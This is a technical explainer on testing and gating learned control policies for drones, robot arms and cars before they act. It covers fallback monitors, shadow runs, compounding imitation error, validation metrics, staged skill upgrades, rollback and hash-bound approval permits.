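On a figure-eight course, the typical distance from the target path was 7 to 19 cm with a 10-second lap and 17 to 29 cm with a 5.5-second lap. On the Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, the general policy was nearly as accurate in the faster laps as a policy trained specifically for that aircraft, with an error of 19 cm compared with 17 cm.

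To test activation, a pilot accelerated a quadrotor to 4.5 m/s by hand and pressed a button that handed control to the policy, which had to bring the aircraft to a hover. The policy succeeded from a zero hidden state, so it can identify an aircraft quickly enough to stabilize it in motion. In another test, someone hit a hovering quadrotor from below and tipped it by more than 90 degrees. The quadrotor lost height but recovered.

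In simulation, the policy kept a quadrotor with a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 12 stable but flew it at a noticeably wrong height. The highest ratio in training was 5. The researchers also avoided pushing the larger real quadrotors to their limits for fear of crashes, so the results provide less evidence of how those aircraft behave near those limits.

The PX4 guide reports no crashes in its developers' experiments but doesn't give the number of flights. Even 100 independent flights without a crash would be compatible with a true crash rate of almost 3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The flight count would also restart at zero for a new weight file.

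### When the fallback can still recover

The *Simplex architecture* combines a learned controller, a conventional one in reserve, and a monitor that decides which of them acts. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety in deep-learning-powered autonomous systems*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) trace the architecture to work from 1994 on testing new controllers safely on critical systems. Engineers later used it to update controllers while a system was running.

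The monitor doesn't need to understand the learned controller. It needs the set $R$ of states from which the fallback controller can return the aircraft to stable flight without a collision. Let $\delta$ be the longest delay between a measurement and the moment when the fallback takes effect. At state $x$, the learned controller may act only if

$$\mathrm{Reach}_\delta(x) \subseteq R,$$

where $\mathrm{Reach}_\delta(x)$ contains every state that the aircraft could pass through during the delay, whatever the learned controller commands.

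A drone sinking at $v = 2$ m/s, with a fallback that can slow the descent at $b = 5$ m/s², needs $v^2/2b = 0.4$ metres to stop if the fallback takes over without delay. If the switch takes 0.2 seconds and the network cuts the motors during that time, the drone falls 0.6 metres and reaches 4 m/s, with gravity at roughly 10 m/s². The fallback then needs another 1.6 metres to stop it. The monitor therefore has to start the switch at a height of at least 2.2 metres, over five times the height needed without the delay.

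Tilt makes the real calculation harder. A policy that turned the drone upside down could drive it towards the ground faster than free fall, and the fallback would first have to turn it upright. Engineers rarely know the exact set $R$, so they use a smaller set that they can calculate.

Nesti and colleagues did this for a pendulum that a neural network balances on a rotating arm. They approximated $R$ by the condition $x^\mathsf{T} P x < 1$, where $x$ holds the two angles and their speeds and $P$ is a matrix computed beforehand for the fallback controller. The monitor switches to the fallback when $x^\mathsf{T} P x$ reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when it is below 0.1, which keeps the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

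This rule does not account for delay, so one bad command could carry the pendulum from just inside the limit to a state from which it cannot recover. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor must predict the state one step ahead to guarantee recovery. They omitted this prediction because computing time was limited and their estimate of $R$ was conservative. No such failure occurred in their experiments.

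Their design contains the network better than PX4 does. The network runs in a virtual machine that cannot directly access the sensors or the motor. A separate virtual machine controls both, runs the monitor and the fallback, and reads the network's output from a message port. The monitor also checks that these messages are recent. Late messages are realistically possible, since the slowest round trip in 10,000 measurements took 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond control period.

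Other recent designs vary the monitor. The monitor in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) checks the learned controller's proposed actions as well as the state. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) discusses calculating the reachable states during operation, which accounts for the delay directly if the calculation finishes in time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) covers several candidate controllers and builds the safe regions at run time, which matters for a drone because a heavier load shrinks $R$.

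The monitor can still be wrong if its state estimate is wrong. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses this by applying the architecture to perception, where learned and safety components work together.

PX4 has the two controllers and a way to switch between them, but its arming checks don't test whether the state is in $R$. A drone diving at the ground can still have perfect estimates and a responsive module. Apart from fixed protections such as a geofence, PX4 relies on the pilot to notice the dive.

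### Trying the mode for a split second

For first flights with RAPTOR, PX4's guide recommends a spring-loaded switch or push button. The pilot takes off in Stabilized mode, presses the button for a split second to activate the policy, and releases it to return to Stabilized mode. If the flight looks normal, the pilot gradually holds the button longer.

The benefit is that the pilot doesn't have to recognize a fault before reacting to it, since the policy loses control when the button comes up in any case. If the drone starts from a hover and the policy cuts the motors for the whole trial of length $T$, the height it needs is

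$$H = \tfrac{1}{2} g T^2 \left(1 + \frac{g}{b}\right).$$

The two terms are the distance the drone falls during the trial and the distance the fallback needs to stop the fall. The table uses a drone whose maximum thrust is 1.5 times its weight, and then the same drone with a load that adds 20 percent to its mass. $T$ includes the time it takes to switch back.

| Length of trial | Height needed, no load | Height needed, with load |
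|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.15 m | 0.25 m |
| 0.3 s | 1.35 m | 2.25 m |
| 1 s | 15 m | 25 m |

These heights assume full thrust as soon as the trial ends. In Stabilized mode, PX4 levels the drone but leaves the thrust to the pilot, so the heights increase if the pilot is slow to raise the throttle. They increase further if the policy has tipped the drone over.

A series of short trials also provides less evidence than its total length suggests. The hidden state resets to zero at each activation, so ten 0.3-second trials test the first 0.3 seconds of adaptation ten times. They don't reveal a slow oscillation that takes several seconds to build up, so it makes sense to lengthen the trials once the short ones go well.

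The spring-loaded button also depends on the radio link. If the signal drops while the button is down, the release never reaches the drone, and the policy stays in control until PX4 detects the loss. If that took half a second, a 0.3-second trial would last 0.8 seconds, and the unloaded drone would need 9.6 metres instead of 1.35.

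## Running a learned policy without letting it act

A drone pilot can test a new network by pressing a button that gives it control for a split second. Before that, engineers want to learn as much as possible by running the policy and logging its commands. This makes some faults easy to find, but others stay hidden however long the policy runs, because the logged commands don't affect the inputs it receives next.

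### Faults during preparation

Loading the weights can have side effects even before the policy runs. Many model files use Python's pickle format, which stores numbers along with instructions for rebuilding objects. These instructions can call functions, so a file that has been tampered with can run a program on the arm's computer as soon as someone loads it.

The machine-learning library PyTorch has a restricted loading option, `weights_only=True`, which is meant to stop a model file from running code when it is loaded. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed a vulnerability, CVE-2025-32434, that let a crafted file run code even with this option turned on. It affected versions up to 2.5.1 and was fixed in 2.6.0. The safetensors format avoids the problem because it holds only numbers and a description of their layout.

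In the start-up sequence for `/dev/arm`, the inference process gives up its rights only after loading the weights, so code in a malicious weights file would run with all of those rights. It is safer for the process to open the file, give up its rights, and only then read the contents.

The first computation may also be slow, because many systems compile parts of the model for the processor and input size on the first run. A policy that normally takes 50 milliseconds might take 20 seconds that first time. A few practice runs during preparation remove this delay, provided they use images of the same size as the cameras produce.

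Wrong *normalization statistics* are harder to notice. Training usually rescales each joint command to a number $z$ near zero, and the control program converts the network's output back with a stored mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$:

$$a = \mu + \sigma z$$

Suppose the network outputs $z = 0.5$ and the mean is zero. With the correct spread of 20 degrees, the joint moves 10 degrees. If the file contains a spread of 40 degrees from another arm's data, the joint moves 20 degrees. Both commands are finite and within the limits. A comparison of specifications like the one in *Nautilus* would not catch the wrong spread, because the observation names and action shapes are the same. Someone has to find the error by comparing the commands with sensible ones for the same images.

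### Shadow runs

In a *shadow run*, the new policy receives live inputs while another controller acts. The factory could let the old policy pick brackets during the day shift, feed the same camera images to the new one and log both sets of commands. If the new commands are consistently twice as large, the wrong spread shows up within minutes. A reversed gripper command shows up just as quickly, because the new policy would command the gripper to open whenever the old one closes it.

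Tesla described this practice in a letter about California's testing programme for autonomous vehicles, quoted in Automotive Testing Technology International. In Tesla's "shadow mode", features run in the background "without actuating vehicle controls". The company compares their output with that of its existing driver assistance system and with what human drivers do. Tesla also said the data comes from hundreds of thousands of customers' cars in normal use.

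A fleet of that size encounters rare situations that no test track would reproduce. Ubergizmo's *tesla autopilot mode runs in shadow mode* (2016) reported a more ambitious use, which was to determine from the recording of an accident whether the software could have avoided it. The recording can show that the software would have braked half a second before the driver did, which at 20 m/s is 10 metres earlier. But whether that would have prevented the accident also depends on how other drivers would have reacted, and the recording shows only how they reacted to the later braking.

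### How mistakes compound

The same gap affects every step of a shadow run. Suppose a steering policy would move the car 2 cm too far to the right every tenth of a second. In the shadow run, the driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the log shows a series of 2 cm disagreements. If the policy were driving, the car would be a metre off after five seconds, and the camera would show a view of the road that it never recorded while the driver was steering, so the log doesn't show how the policy would respond to it.

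Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can matter. They considered a policy trained to imitate an expert. In a shadow run, the acting controller takes the expert's place. Let $e$ be the average probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in the states that the expert visits. Let $T$ be the number of steps in the task, with a cost between 0 and 1 for each step. The argument then goes as follows:

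1. Until its first mistake, the policy is in the same states as the expert. The chance that it makes its first mistake at any particular step is therefore, on average, at most $e$.
2. After a mistake, it may be in a state that the expert never visits, where the measured error rate no longer applies. In the worst case, every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most $T$.
3. There are $T$ steps at which the first mistake can happen, each with an average chance of at most $e$ and an extra cost of at most $T$. The expected extra cost is therefore at most $T \times e \times T$.

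If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of the policy and $J(\pi^*)$ that of the expert, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 e.$$

A policy that agrees with the expert 99.9 percent of the time has $e = 0.001$. At ten commands per second, a 100-second task has $T = 1000$ steps. The bound on the extra cost is $1000^2 \times 0.001 = 1000$. The total cost of 1,000 steps can never exceed 1,000, so the bound is vacuous and allows even a policy that fails at every step.

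Real policies usually do better than the worst case, but quadratic growth does occur in some problems. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence prediction task by Kääriäinen as an example. The formula for that task corresponds to a simple pattern in which one mistake makes every later prediction wrong until a second mistake cancels it. The table uses $e = 0.001$.

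| Steps | Expected mistakes if they did not compound | Kääriäinen's task | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

The bound on the extra cost is smaller if the expert could recover quickly from any mistake the policy makes. If a single mistake adds at most $u$ to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most $uTe$, which for $u = 5$ is 5 instead of 1,000. However, $e$ must now be the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, which a shadow run can't measure.

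DAgger, a training method from Ross and colleagues, runs the policy, gets the right action from the expert for each state the policy reaches, and retrains the policy on all the data so far. The policy therefore has to act, at least in a simulator.

### Continuous commands

The bound assumes that an action either matches the expert's or doesn't. This suits a choice between a few options, such as "open" and "close", but a joint speed will almost never match exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) found that compounding can be much worse in this case. In some tasks, even if the machine naturally damps disturbances, any smooth policy without randomness makes errors that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

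For example, a position error of 0.1 mm that grows by 5 percent per step reaches about 13 mm after 100 steps and 1.7 metres after 200. If it shrank by 5 percent per step, it would soon become negligible. The recordings may not show whether the error will grow or shrink. Simchowitz and colleagues' proof uses pairs of machines that no one could distinguish using the demonstrations alone, and a policy that imitates the expert well makes at least one machine in each pair unstable.

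The result does not necessarily hold for policies that choose randomly among several motions or commit to several commands at once, or for ordinary imitation when the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines the last two of these remedies. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the machine itself amplifies disturbances, demonstrations alone are not enough for any training method.

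Measurements suggest that the problem is common. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tested how disturbances develop while trained policies control simulated arms in three benchmarks. In one setting, only 3 to 88 of the tested points per task were clearly stable, while hundreds were not.

A shadow run can also make a policy's job easier than it will be once the policy acts. According to *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026), learned policies rely on the robot's own state, such as its joint positions, to compensate for noisy perception. When the policy acts, those positions reflect its past errors. In a shadow run, they come from a controller that is doing the job properly, so they are a good guide to what the policy should do next.

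### Open-loop scores and driving

Researchers have compared open-loop scores with closed-loop performance to see how much this matters. They often use a *rank correlation*, which is 1 if two measures put the candidates in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and around 0 if they are unrelated. If the open-loop score measures error, a good predictor has a correlation close to −1 with closed-loop success.

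In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compiled published results for self-driving models. For seven models, they compared path error (the distance between the predicted path and the human driver's) with the driving score in CARLA, a simulator in which the model controls the car and other traffic reacts. They report a correlation of −0.36, which is not statistically significant, but the correlation calculated from their published table is about −0.14. UniAD had the smallest path error but the second-lowest driving score.

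NAVSIM's open-loop score tracked closed-loop driving performance much more closely. It checks a planned four-second path for problems such as collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. Across eight models, the total score had a correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance. However, SafeDrive ranked third on NAVSIM and only fifth in closed-loop driving. It had the best collision score, but it drove so cautiously that the simulator penalized it for being too slow.

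Eight models are a small sample, and the closed-loop results also come from a simulator. *iPad* (2025) avoided some of the differences between models by testing 20 checkpoints (saved training stages) of a single driving model. Checkpoints with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed loop. The suggested explanation is that the other cars in a recording don't react. If the model brakes to let a car merge, that car still merges exactly as it did in the recording.

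Open-loop scores can also be low for good driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they often count valid alternatives to the human driver's choice as errors. If the human driver passed a parked van on the left and the model would have waited behind it, the model scores poorly even though waiting was reasonable.

### Open-loop scores and robot arms

*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 checkpoints of robot-arm policies on 49 simulated tasks. The error between the policies' commands and the demonstrated ones had a rank correlation of −0.61 with success. Much of this error came from differences that hardly matter, such as how high the arm lifts a bottle on the way to its target. The researchers had an AI agent mark the critical moments, such as the grasp, and measured the error only there. With adjustments for timing and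 for how the robot executes commands, the correlation strengthened to −0.87. It weakened to −0.69 on tasks not in the training data.

Ordinary error was especially misleading for the five checkpoints that the researchers trained on different amounts of data, because those with higher error tended to succeed more often.

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) measured the command errors of 82 checkpoints from four kinds of policy on 25 recorded demonstrations held out from training. Cowling compared these errors with the results of 930 runs on an inexpensive arm, which had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Among versions trained on 200 demonstrations, the order from lowest to highest error was nearly the order from least to most successful. The version with the lowest error was a Diffusion Policy model, and runs with that type of model, across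 all amounts of training data, succeeded 3 times in 110.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because Cowling measured errors over 24 future steps for Diffusion Policy and up to 100 for the others, and errors grow with distance into the future. But the main problem was that in 96 percent of Diffusion Policy's runs, the arm never left its starting position. Its training recordings began with a pause before the demonstrator moved, so the policy had learned to hold still when the arm was at rest. Holding still counts as correct when compared with the recording during that pause, and no recording shows an arm that fails to start, because every demonstrator eventually moves.

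After Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70, though the error looked slightly worse. But Jang and colleagues found that cutting pauses leaves policies without any examples of waiting.

Command error on the recordings predicted success much better in runs where the arm started moving. In those runs, the rank correlation between the two was −0.81 for SmolVLA. When trained on 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and π0.5 had almost the same error, and in runs that started they had almost the same success rate, 71 and 73 percent respectively. Over all runs, SmolVLA succeeded in only 38 percent because it often failed to start, whereas π0.5 always started.

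Cowling's study covers one task and one arm, in dimmer light than in the demonstrations. It suggests a useful test for a policy in the non-acting state, which is to show the policy the arm at rest and check whether its commands would move the arm within a second. The factory could run this test at two in the morning with its own cameras and lighting. Cowling has not yet tested how well it predicts whether a policy will start moving the arm when allowed to act.

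### Simulators and learned world models

The October 2026 survey *Physical AI* (not the Shanghai monograph with the same main title) cites an older comparison of six versions of a Google robot's policy. Agreement between the policy's actions and recorded actions had an average correlation of 0.31 with success on the real robot. Success in closed-loop tests, run in a simulator designed to look like the real scene, had a correlation of 0.92 with real success.

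That makes simulation a much better test than comparing individual commands, at least when the simulator closely matches the robot and the task. When it doesn't, results can change a lot. In *Nautilus*, π0.5 completed 97 percent of tasks in one simulated benchmark and 18.6 percent in another, and a released version could not do the researchers' real pick-and-place task without more training.

Building an accurate simulator for every factory cell takes a lot of work. Engineers can instead use recordings to train a *learned world model*, a network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and a command. The policy then responds to the predicted images. But errors can compound in the world model too, since each predicted image depends on the previous one. If the recordings contain hardly any dropped brackets, the model may predict a successful grasp where the real gripper would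 miss. It is least reliable in unfamiliar states, which are the ones a shadow run leaves out.

### Proofs about networks

*Formal verification* of a neural network can cover an infinite number of inputs, which testing them one at a time cannot do. The engineer specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and the tool tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set. For example, it might prove that a joint command stays below 30 degrees per second for every combination of joint positions in a given range.

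In 2017, the tool Reluplex proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Current tools such as α,β-CROWN handle much larger networks, and benchmarks in the field's annual competition have included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But proofs for networks of that size typically concern small changes to one given image. Nobody can write down a formula that covers every image of a bracket in a bin, so no tool can prove that the policy will grasp the bracket in every such case. Vision-language-action policies are also larger than that classifier, with hundreds of millions to billions of parameters.

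Even a complete proof about the network doesn't guarantee how the arm will move. A tool might prove that, from every position, the rail policy commands a move of half the remaining distance to a tray at 10 cm. But if someone sets the wrong units and the motor moves four times as far as commanded, an arm starting at 0 will move to 20 cm, then back to 0, and keep swinging, even though the proof is still correct.

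Verifying the loop also requires a mathematical model of the machine. The tool starts with a set of possible states, computes every command the network could give and every state those commands could lead to, and repeats this for each step. It has to overestimate these sets to keep the calculation manageable, so they grow and may eventually include collisions that can't happen. Today this works mainly for machines with about a dozen state variables or fewer and networks with up to a few hundred neurons, over short periods. RAPTOR's 2,084-parameter policy is close to this range, though its memory makes the calculation harder.

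### How much a clean record proves

Statistics needs no model of the machine or the network. Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial. The chance of no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for a small $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. If the arm picks 300 brackets without dropping any, the true rate could still be 1 percent. At 10,000 brackets a day, that would be 100 drops a day. Showing that the rate is below one drop a day would take 30,000 picks without a drop.

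Tesla's *Article 39* reports 793,000 miles of supervised driving in eight European countries without a collision due to the system's performance. By the rule of three, this puts the rate of such collisions below one per 264,000 miles. The United States has a little more than one road death per 100 million miles, so showing a comparable rate would take about 250 million miles without a death. Because a human driver could intervene before a collision, the Tesla result applies to the system and driver together.

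The company also counts 230,000 tests of individual situations, such as roundabouts, without a safety-critical event. If the tests are independent, this gives a limit of one in 77,000. But the tests took place on fixed routes, so many may have repeated the same roundabout, and the real limit is probably higher.

In a shadow run, the rule limits only the error rate $e$ in states the acting controller reaches. To bring the bound $T^2e$ down to one mistake in a 1,000-step task, $e$ must be at most one in a million. Showing this takes three million steps without a mistake, or 83 hours at ten commands per second. Consecutive camera images are almost identical, so the steps are far from independent and the run would have to be much longer. Someone would also have to decide how far two joint speeds may differ before the difference counts as a mistake, and once any difference is allowed, the bound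 no longer applies as it stands.

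## An experiment with staged upgrades of robot skills

No single test covers everything a new policy may do after activation, so engineers often run several, each more realistic than the last, and stop at the first failure. *Governed Capability Evolution* makes this a fixed procedure for robot skills and measures what it catches. In its design, a robot has a permanent planner and replaceable skills for grasping, aligning and placing objects. Each new skill version enters a registry as a candidate. The planner can call only active versions, so the candidate stays in a non-acting state while the checks run.

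### Four compatibility checks

Every skill comes with a *manifest*, a file that lists its inputs, outputs, permissions, dependencies and recovery functions. The checks use the manifest and test runs to compare the candidate with the active version and with the rest of the system:

- *Interface*: the existing planner must be able to call the new version without changes.
- *Policy*, here in the sense of operating rules: the current rules must cover everything the new version can do. A candidate that asks for direct access to the motors may fail.
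- *Behaviour*: the checker compares six averages from test runs, which are success, execution time, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recovery actions.
- *Recovery*: the system must still be able to recognize a failure, abort safely, switch to a fallback and restore the old version.

The paper gives the example of a grasping skill whose new version grips 40 percent harder and skips an alignment check before each grasp. The new version succeeds more often, and its commands all stay within the force limit, so a filter on individual commands lets them through. But anomalies rise from 5 to 18 percent, and the rollback procedure relied on the alignment check. These problems show up only when someone compares the two versions.

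A good result on one check cannot offset a failure on another. An interface failure ends the process, and a gap in the rules leads to rejection or human review. A candidate that behaves badly may continue only in tests.

### From registration to rollback

A candidate goes through seven stages:

1. The registry stores it with its origin and declared changes.
2. The four checks run.
3. In a *sandbox*, an isolated test environment, it does ordinary tasks and then the same tasks with noise, delays and missing tools.
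4. It does a shadow run alongside the active version.
5. The activation gate opens or stays shut.
6. A monitor watches the new version and can restrict it, call a person or order a rollback.
7. If necessary, the system restores the old version and records what happened.

The gate opens only if

$$\theta(\kappa_I, \kappa_P, \kappa_B, \kappa_R, S, \Delta, \Gamma) = 1.$$

The four $\kappa$ values are the results of the checks, $S$ is the sandbox result, and $\Delta$ measures how much the two versions' outputs differed in the shadow run. $\Gamma$ describes the setting, so a candidate may pass for use in a simulator and fail for use on a robot that works among people. The rule $\theta$ returns 1 if all four checks are acceptable and $\Delta$ is below a threshold.

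That threshold is hard to choose. An improved skill must behave differently from the old one, so a strict limit on $\Delta$ would reject it, while a loose limit lets regressions through. The shadow run also covers only situations that the old version gets into.

### Results over six rounds

The researchers tested the procedure on a simulated arm in PyBullet, a physics simulator, using ROS 2 for messaging. In each of six rounds, the robot received a new candidate for one skill. They compared staged upgrades with direct replacement, which activates every candidate at once, and with a robot that never upgrades. They ran each approach with 15 random seeds. The table shows results from the last round, with standard deviations where they matter most.

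| | Never upgrade | Direct replacement | Staged upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5 ± 2.8% | 72.9 ± 11.9% | 67.4 ± 5.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60 ± 49% | 0% |
| Episodes with a rule violation or near-violation | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

An *unsafe activation* is an activated version that later causes unsafe execution. With one candidate per round, the rate in a single run is probably either 0 or 100 percent. Nine runs at 100 percent and six at 0 would give exactly the reported average and spread, so "60 percent" most likely means that the last upgrade was unsafe in nine of the 15 runs. The rate reached 100 percent in round 4 but was lower at the end, which suggests that it depended on which candidate arrived in each round.

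The definition also sets no safety limits on force, speed or distance. A version that could crush a bracket counts as safe if it crushed none during the test episodes.

Never upgrading was just as safe as upgrading in stages. Staged upgrades raised task success by 1.9 percentage points compared with never upgrading, which is less than the spread between runs and about a quarter of the 7.4 points that direct replacement gained. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the procedure blocked the bad versions it met, but weak evidence that it let useful ones through.

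### Faults made to fit the checks

The researchers built the candidates themselves, six sound and eight faulty for each skill. The planned faults were changed parameters, extra permissions, aggressive or repetitive motion, and missing recovery functions, with two candidates for each type of fault.

The stage 2 checks blocked 18 of the 24 faulty candidates and accepted all 18 sound ones. However, the three skills received the same eight faults and got the same scores, so the checks effectively caught six of eight distinct faults. The two they missed were only slightly off on several measures. In the run whose scores the paper publishes, the lowest recovery score was 0.97, well above the 0.80 threshold, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether the recovery check works.

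Testing an interface check with faults designed to break the interface is also somewhat circular. The paper acknowledges this and suggests testing with faults that arise in real training, such as *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high training score without doing the task properly.

Later stages exposed problems that the checks had missed. Of the regressions detected in the sandbox and shadow runs, 60 percent appeared in the sandbox and 40 percent in the shadow runs. These percentages are based on detections, about 80 per run, and one faulty candidate can cause several. Unstable retries appeared only in shadow runs, where the timing was closer to normal operation.

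To estimate what each stage contributed, the researchers recalculated the results without it. The share of unsafe activations would have been 6.2 percent without shadow runs, 12.5 percent without the sandbox, and 16.7 percent with only the interface and rule checks. They took these figures from records of the full procedure instead of repeating the experiment for each case, so the figures do not account for ways the system might have behaved differently with a stage removed.

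The experiment used no real robot, and the "live" inputs for the shadow runs also came from a simulator. It is not entirely clear how much the results relied on physics simulation, because the paper reports about 3 milliseconds for a sandbox test in its "simulated environment" but 2 to 5 seconds per candidate to run all the pre-activation tests in PyBullet.

### The cost of rejecting sound candidates

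A gate that rejects every candidate is safe but useless, so a gate's rejections of sound candidates matter as much as the faults it blocks. In the screening test, the gate rejected no sound candidates. But when the researchers ran the procedure under three sets of operating rules, it blocked every faulty candidate and apparently more than half of the sound ones: 54.4 percent under the rules for simulation, 58.9 percent under the rules for a real robot and 64.4 percent under the rules for a robot among people.

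The paper labels these figures as false accepts, but the accompanying text explains them as rejections, and there can be no false accepts if every faulty candidate was blocked. The figures also match 49, 53 and 58 out of 90 sound candidates (five runs with 18 each).

In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback with skills that a robot had actually learned, though again in simulation. Several of them also worked on the staged-upgrade experiment, and they used the same kind of skill module but a simpler gate. Two robot arms had to put a peg in a hole. After each round of training, the gate ran the candidate and the active version for 30 episodes each and rejected the candidate if its average reward was more than 10 percent lower.

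The experiment had four runs of 13 rounds each. In three rounds of each run, the researchers damaged the candidate by adding random noise to its weights. The gate rejected all 12 damaged candidates, but this was close to guaranteed because the researchers had chosen the noise to reduce the reward by well over 10 percent. The gate also rejected 22.5 percent of the candidates without added noise. The rate was 0 percent in two runs and 40 and 50 percent in the other two. Nobody knows how many of these rejected candidates were good, because training alone can make a policy worse.

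Some wrong rejections are unavoidable when a gate relies on a limited number of test episodes. Suppose the reward in a single episode typically varies by 40 percent of the average. The difference between two averages over $n$ episodes then has a standard deviation of

$$40\% \times \sqrt{2/n},$$

or about 10 percent for $n = 30$. The table assumes normally distributed differences and the same 10 percent limit.

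| Episodes per version | Chance of rejecting an equally good candidate | Chance of accepting one that is 16 percent worse |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17% | 28% |
| 120 | 3% | 12% |

Running more episodes reduces both errors, while changing the limit reduces one and increases the other. Retests also have to be capped, because a team that keeps resubmitting the same bad candidate has a 63 percent chance of passing within three attempts at 30 episodes each.

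The rejection rates of 0, 0, 40 and 50 percent are probably too uneven to be explained by chance alone. In the two runs with many rejections, training may have produced worse or more erratic candidates.

### A safety layer that stopped the robot

Qin and colleagues also tested a layer that checks each action just before the robot carries it out. On five of six tasks, it prevented 98 to 100 percent of the violations that deliberately unsafe commands would otherwise have caused, mostly by keeping the robot from moving.

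The configuration included a forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace, and the software widened this zone by 8 cm on each side. Whenever the arm was inside the zone, the layer replaced the whole command with zeros, even if the command would have moved the arm out. This happened on 75 to 100 percent of steps, and the robot completed no tasks.

The share of discarded commands is stronger evidence of the problem than the zero success rate. Four of the tasks used untrained policies, and even without the layer, only the peg task had any successes, one in 50 episodes.

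An earlier version of the test had a second fault. The program never passed the arm's position to the safety layer, which therefore treated the arm as if it were at the centre of the forbidden zone and blocked every action. The results looked excellent because the researchers had recorded violations, blocked actions and computing time, but not whether the robot finished its task.

They recommend running a known-good movement through such a layer before testing it with dangerous ones. For the bracket-picking arm, the technician could replay a normal pick with the old policy and confirm that the forwarder lets it through once the gate is open. Otherwise, if the arm stands still under a new policy, the supervisor might blame the policy when the forwarder is blocking it.

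On the two-armed task, the layer removed only 35 percent of violations because it monitored just one arm. It let through commands that drove the other arm out of bounds, the same kind of containment failure as the factory's forgotten gripper connection.

### Rolling back a learned skill

Restoring an old version is simple in software because the registry still has the weights. In the staged-upgrade experiment, rolling back restored a safe, working state in 79.6 percent of 240 attempts (79.8 percent in the abstract). The researchers triggered these rollbacks by adding sensor noise, moving objects, delaying the motors, or doing all three. These disturbances also affect the old version, so returning to it may not solve the problem.

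Simulation also makes rollback easier because PyBullet can restore an earlier state instantly. If a real arm is pressing a bracket against the tray when a rollback starts, it has to move away safely first.

The system also has to detect faults. Qin and colleagues tested a monitor that restored the previous version when the reward fell more than 15 percent below its recent median. It caught nine of 12 damaged versions and raised no false alarms in the undamaged rounds. All three misses were in one run, where the reward fell by 6 to 13.4 percent. A version whose damage stays below the limit could remain in operation indefinitely.

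Switching between learned policies in the middle of a task is also risky. In another part of the study, four policies took turns on the peg task on a fixed schedule. They often got the peg into the hole, but the next policy usually lost it. Averaged over four runs, the peg was still in place at the end of 2 percent of the episodes in which it had gone in, compared with 73 percent for a single policy with the same total training. In a separate test, letting whichever policy had inserted the peg keep control raised this share from 7 to 57 percent.

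Each policy had trained alone from a standard starting position, so it had little experience of the situations the others left behind. An old version that takes over during a rollback has a similar problem. The factory arm is safer if it puts down the bracket, returns to the start pose under a conventional controller and only then hands control to the old policy.

### Tying approval to exact files

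An approval of "version 1.3" is reliable only if that label still refers to the weights that were checked. A *cryptographic hash* is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single weight changes it. The registry in *Governed Capability Evolution* lists a hash of the interface manifest but no hash of the weights. If the update server replaced the weights at 2:20 but not the manifest, the manifest's hash would still match.

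*RoboLineage* (2026), an open-source system for managing robot training data, extends the record back to the recordings used to train a policy. It freezes the chosen recordings in a *dataset lock* before training and links the finished policy to this lock, to its parent policy and to the version of the training code. It also links this history to the decision to deploy, hold or roll back the policy, or to collect more data. If a set of recordings later turns out to be faulty, the team can look up which policies were trained on it.

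A complete record doesn't make the data good. In a test with 500 recordings of robot tasks, experts rejected 194, but the system still admitted about four of these (2.1 percent) to the training set, and their hashes would be correct.

The record also has no effect on the arm unless something enforces it. The factory's supervisor could issue a *permit*, a signed message containing the hashes of the weights, normalization statistics, calibration and control software, the arm's serial number, and an expiry time. The forwarder opens the gate only if the signature is valid, the permit has not expired, and the hashes match what is loaded. Databases make the same kind of version comparison at commit, but with counters instead of hashes.

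A trusted program has to calculate the hashes while it loads the files. If the inference process reported them itself, a tampered process could send the approved values and run something else.

The supervisor may also need to withdraw an approval, for example because brackets start falling at seven. It can send a revocation message, but the message won't arrive if the network connection is broken. Short-lived permits cover this case, because the forwarder closes the gate when no renewal arrives. At ten commands a second, a one-minute permit lets a disconnected arm carry out up to 600 more commands. A one-second permit reduces this to ten, but every network interruption longer than a second stops production. The factory can send revocation messages for speed and use one-minute permits in case a message doesn't arrive.

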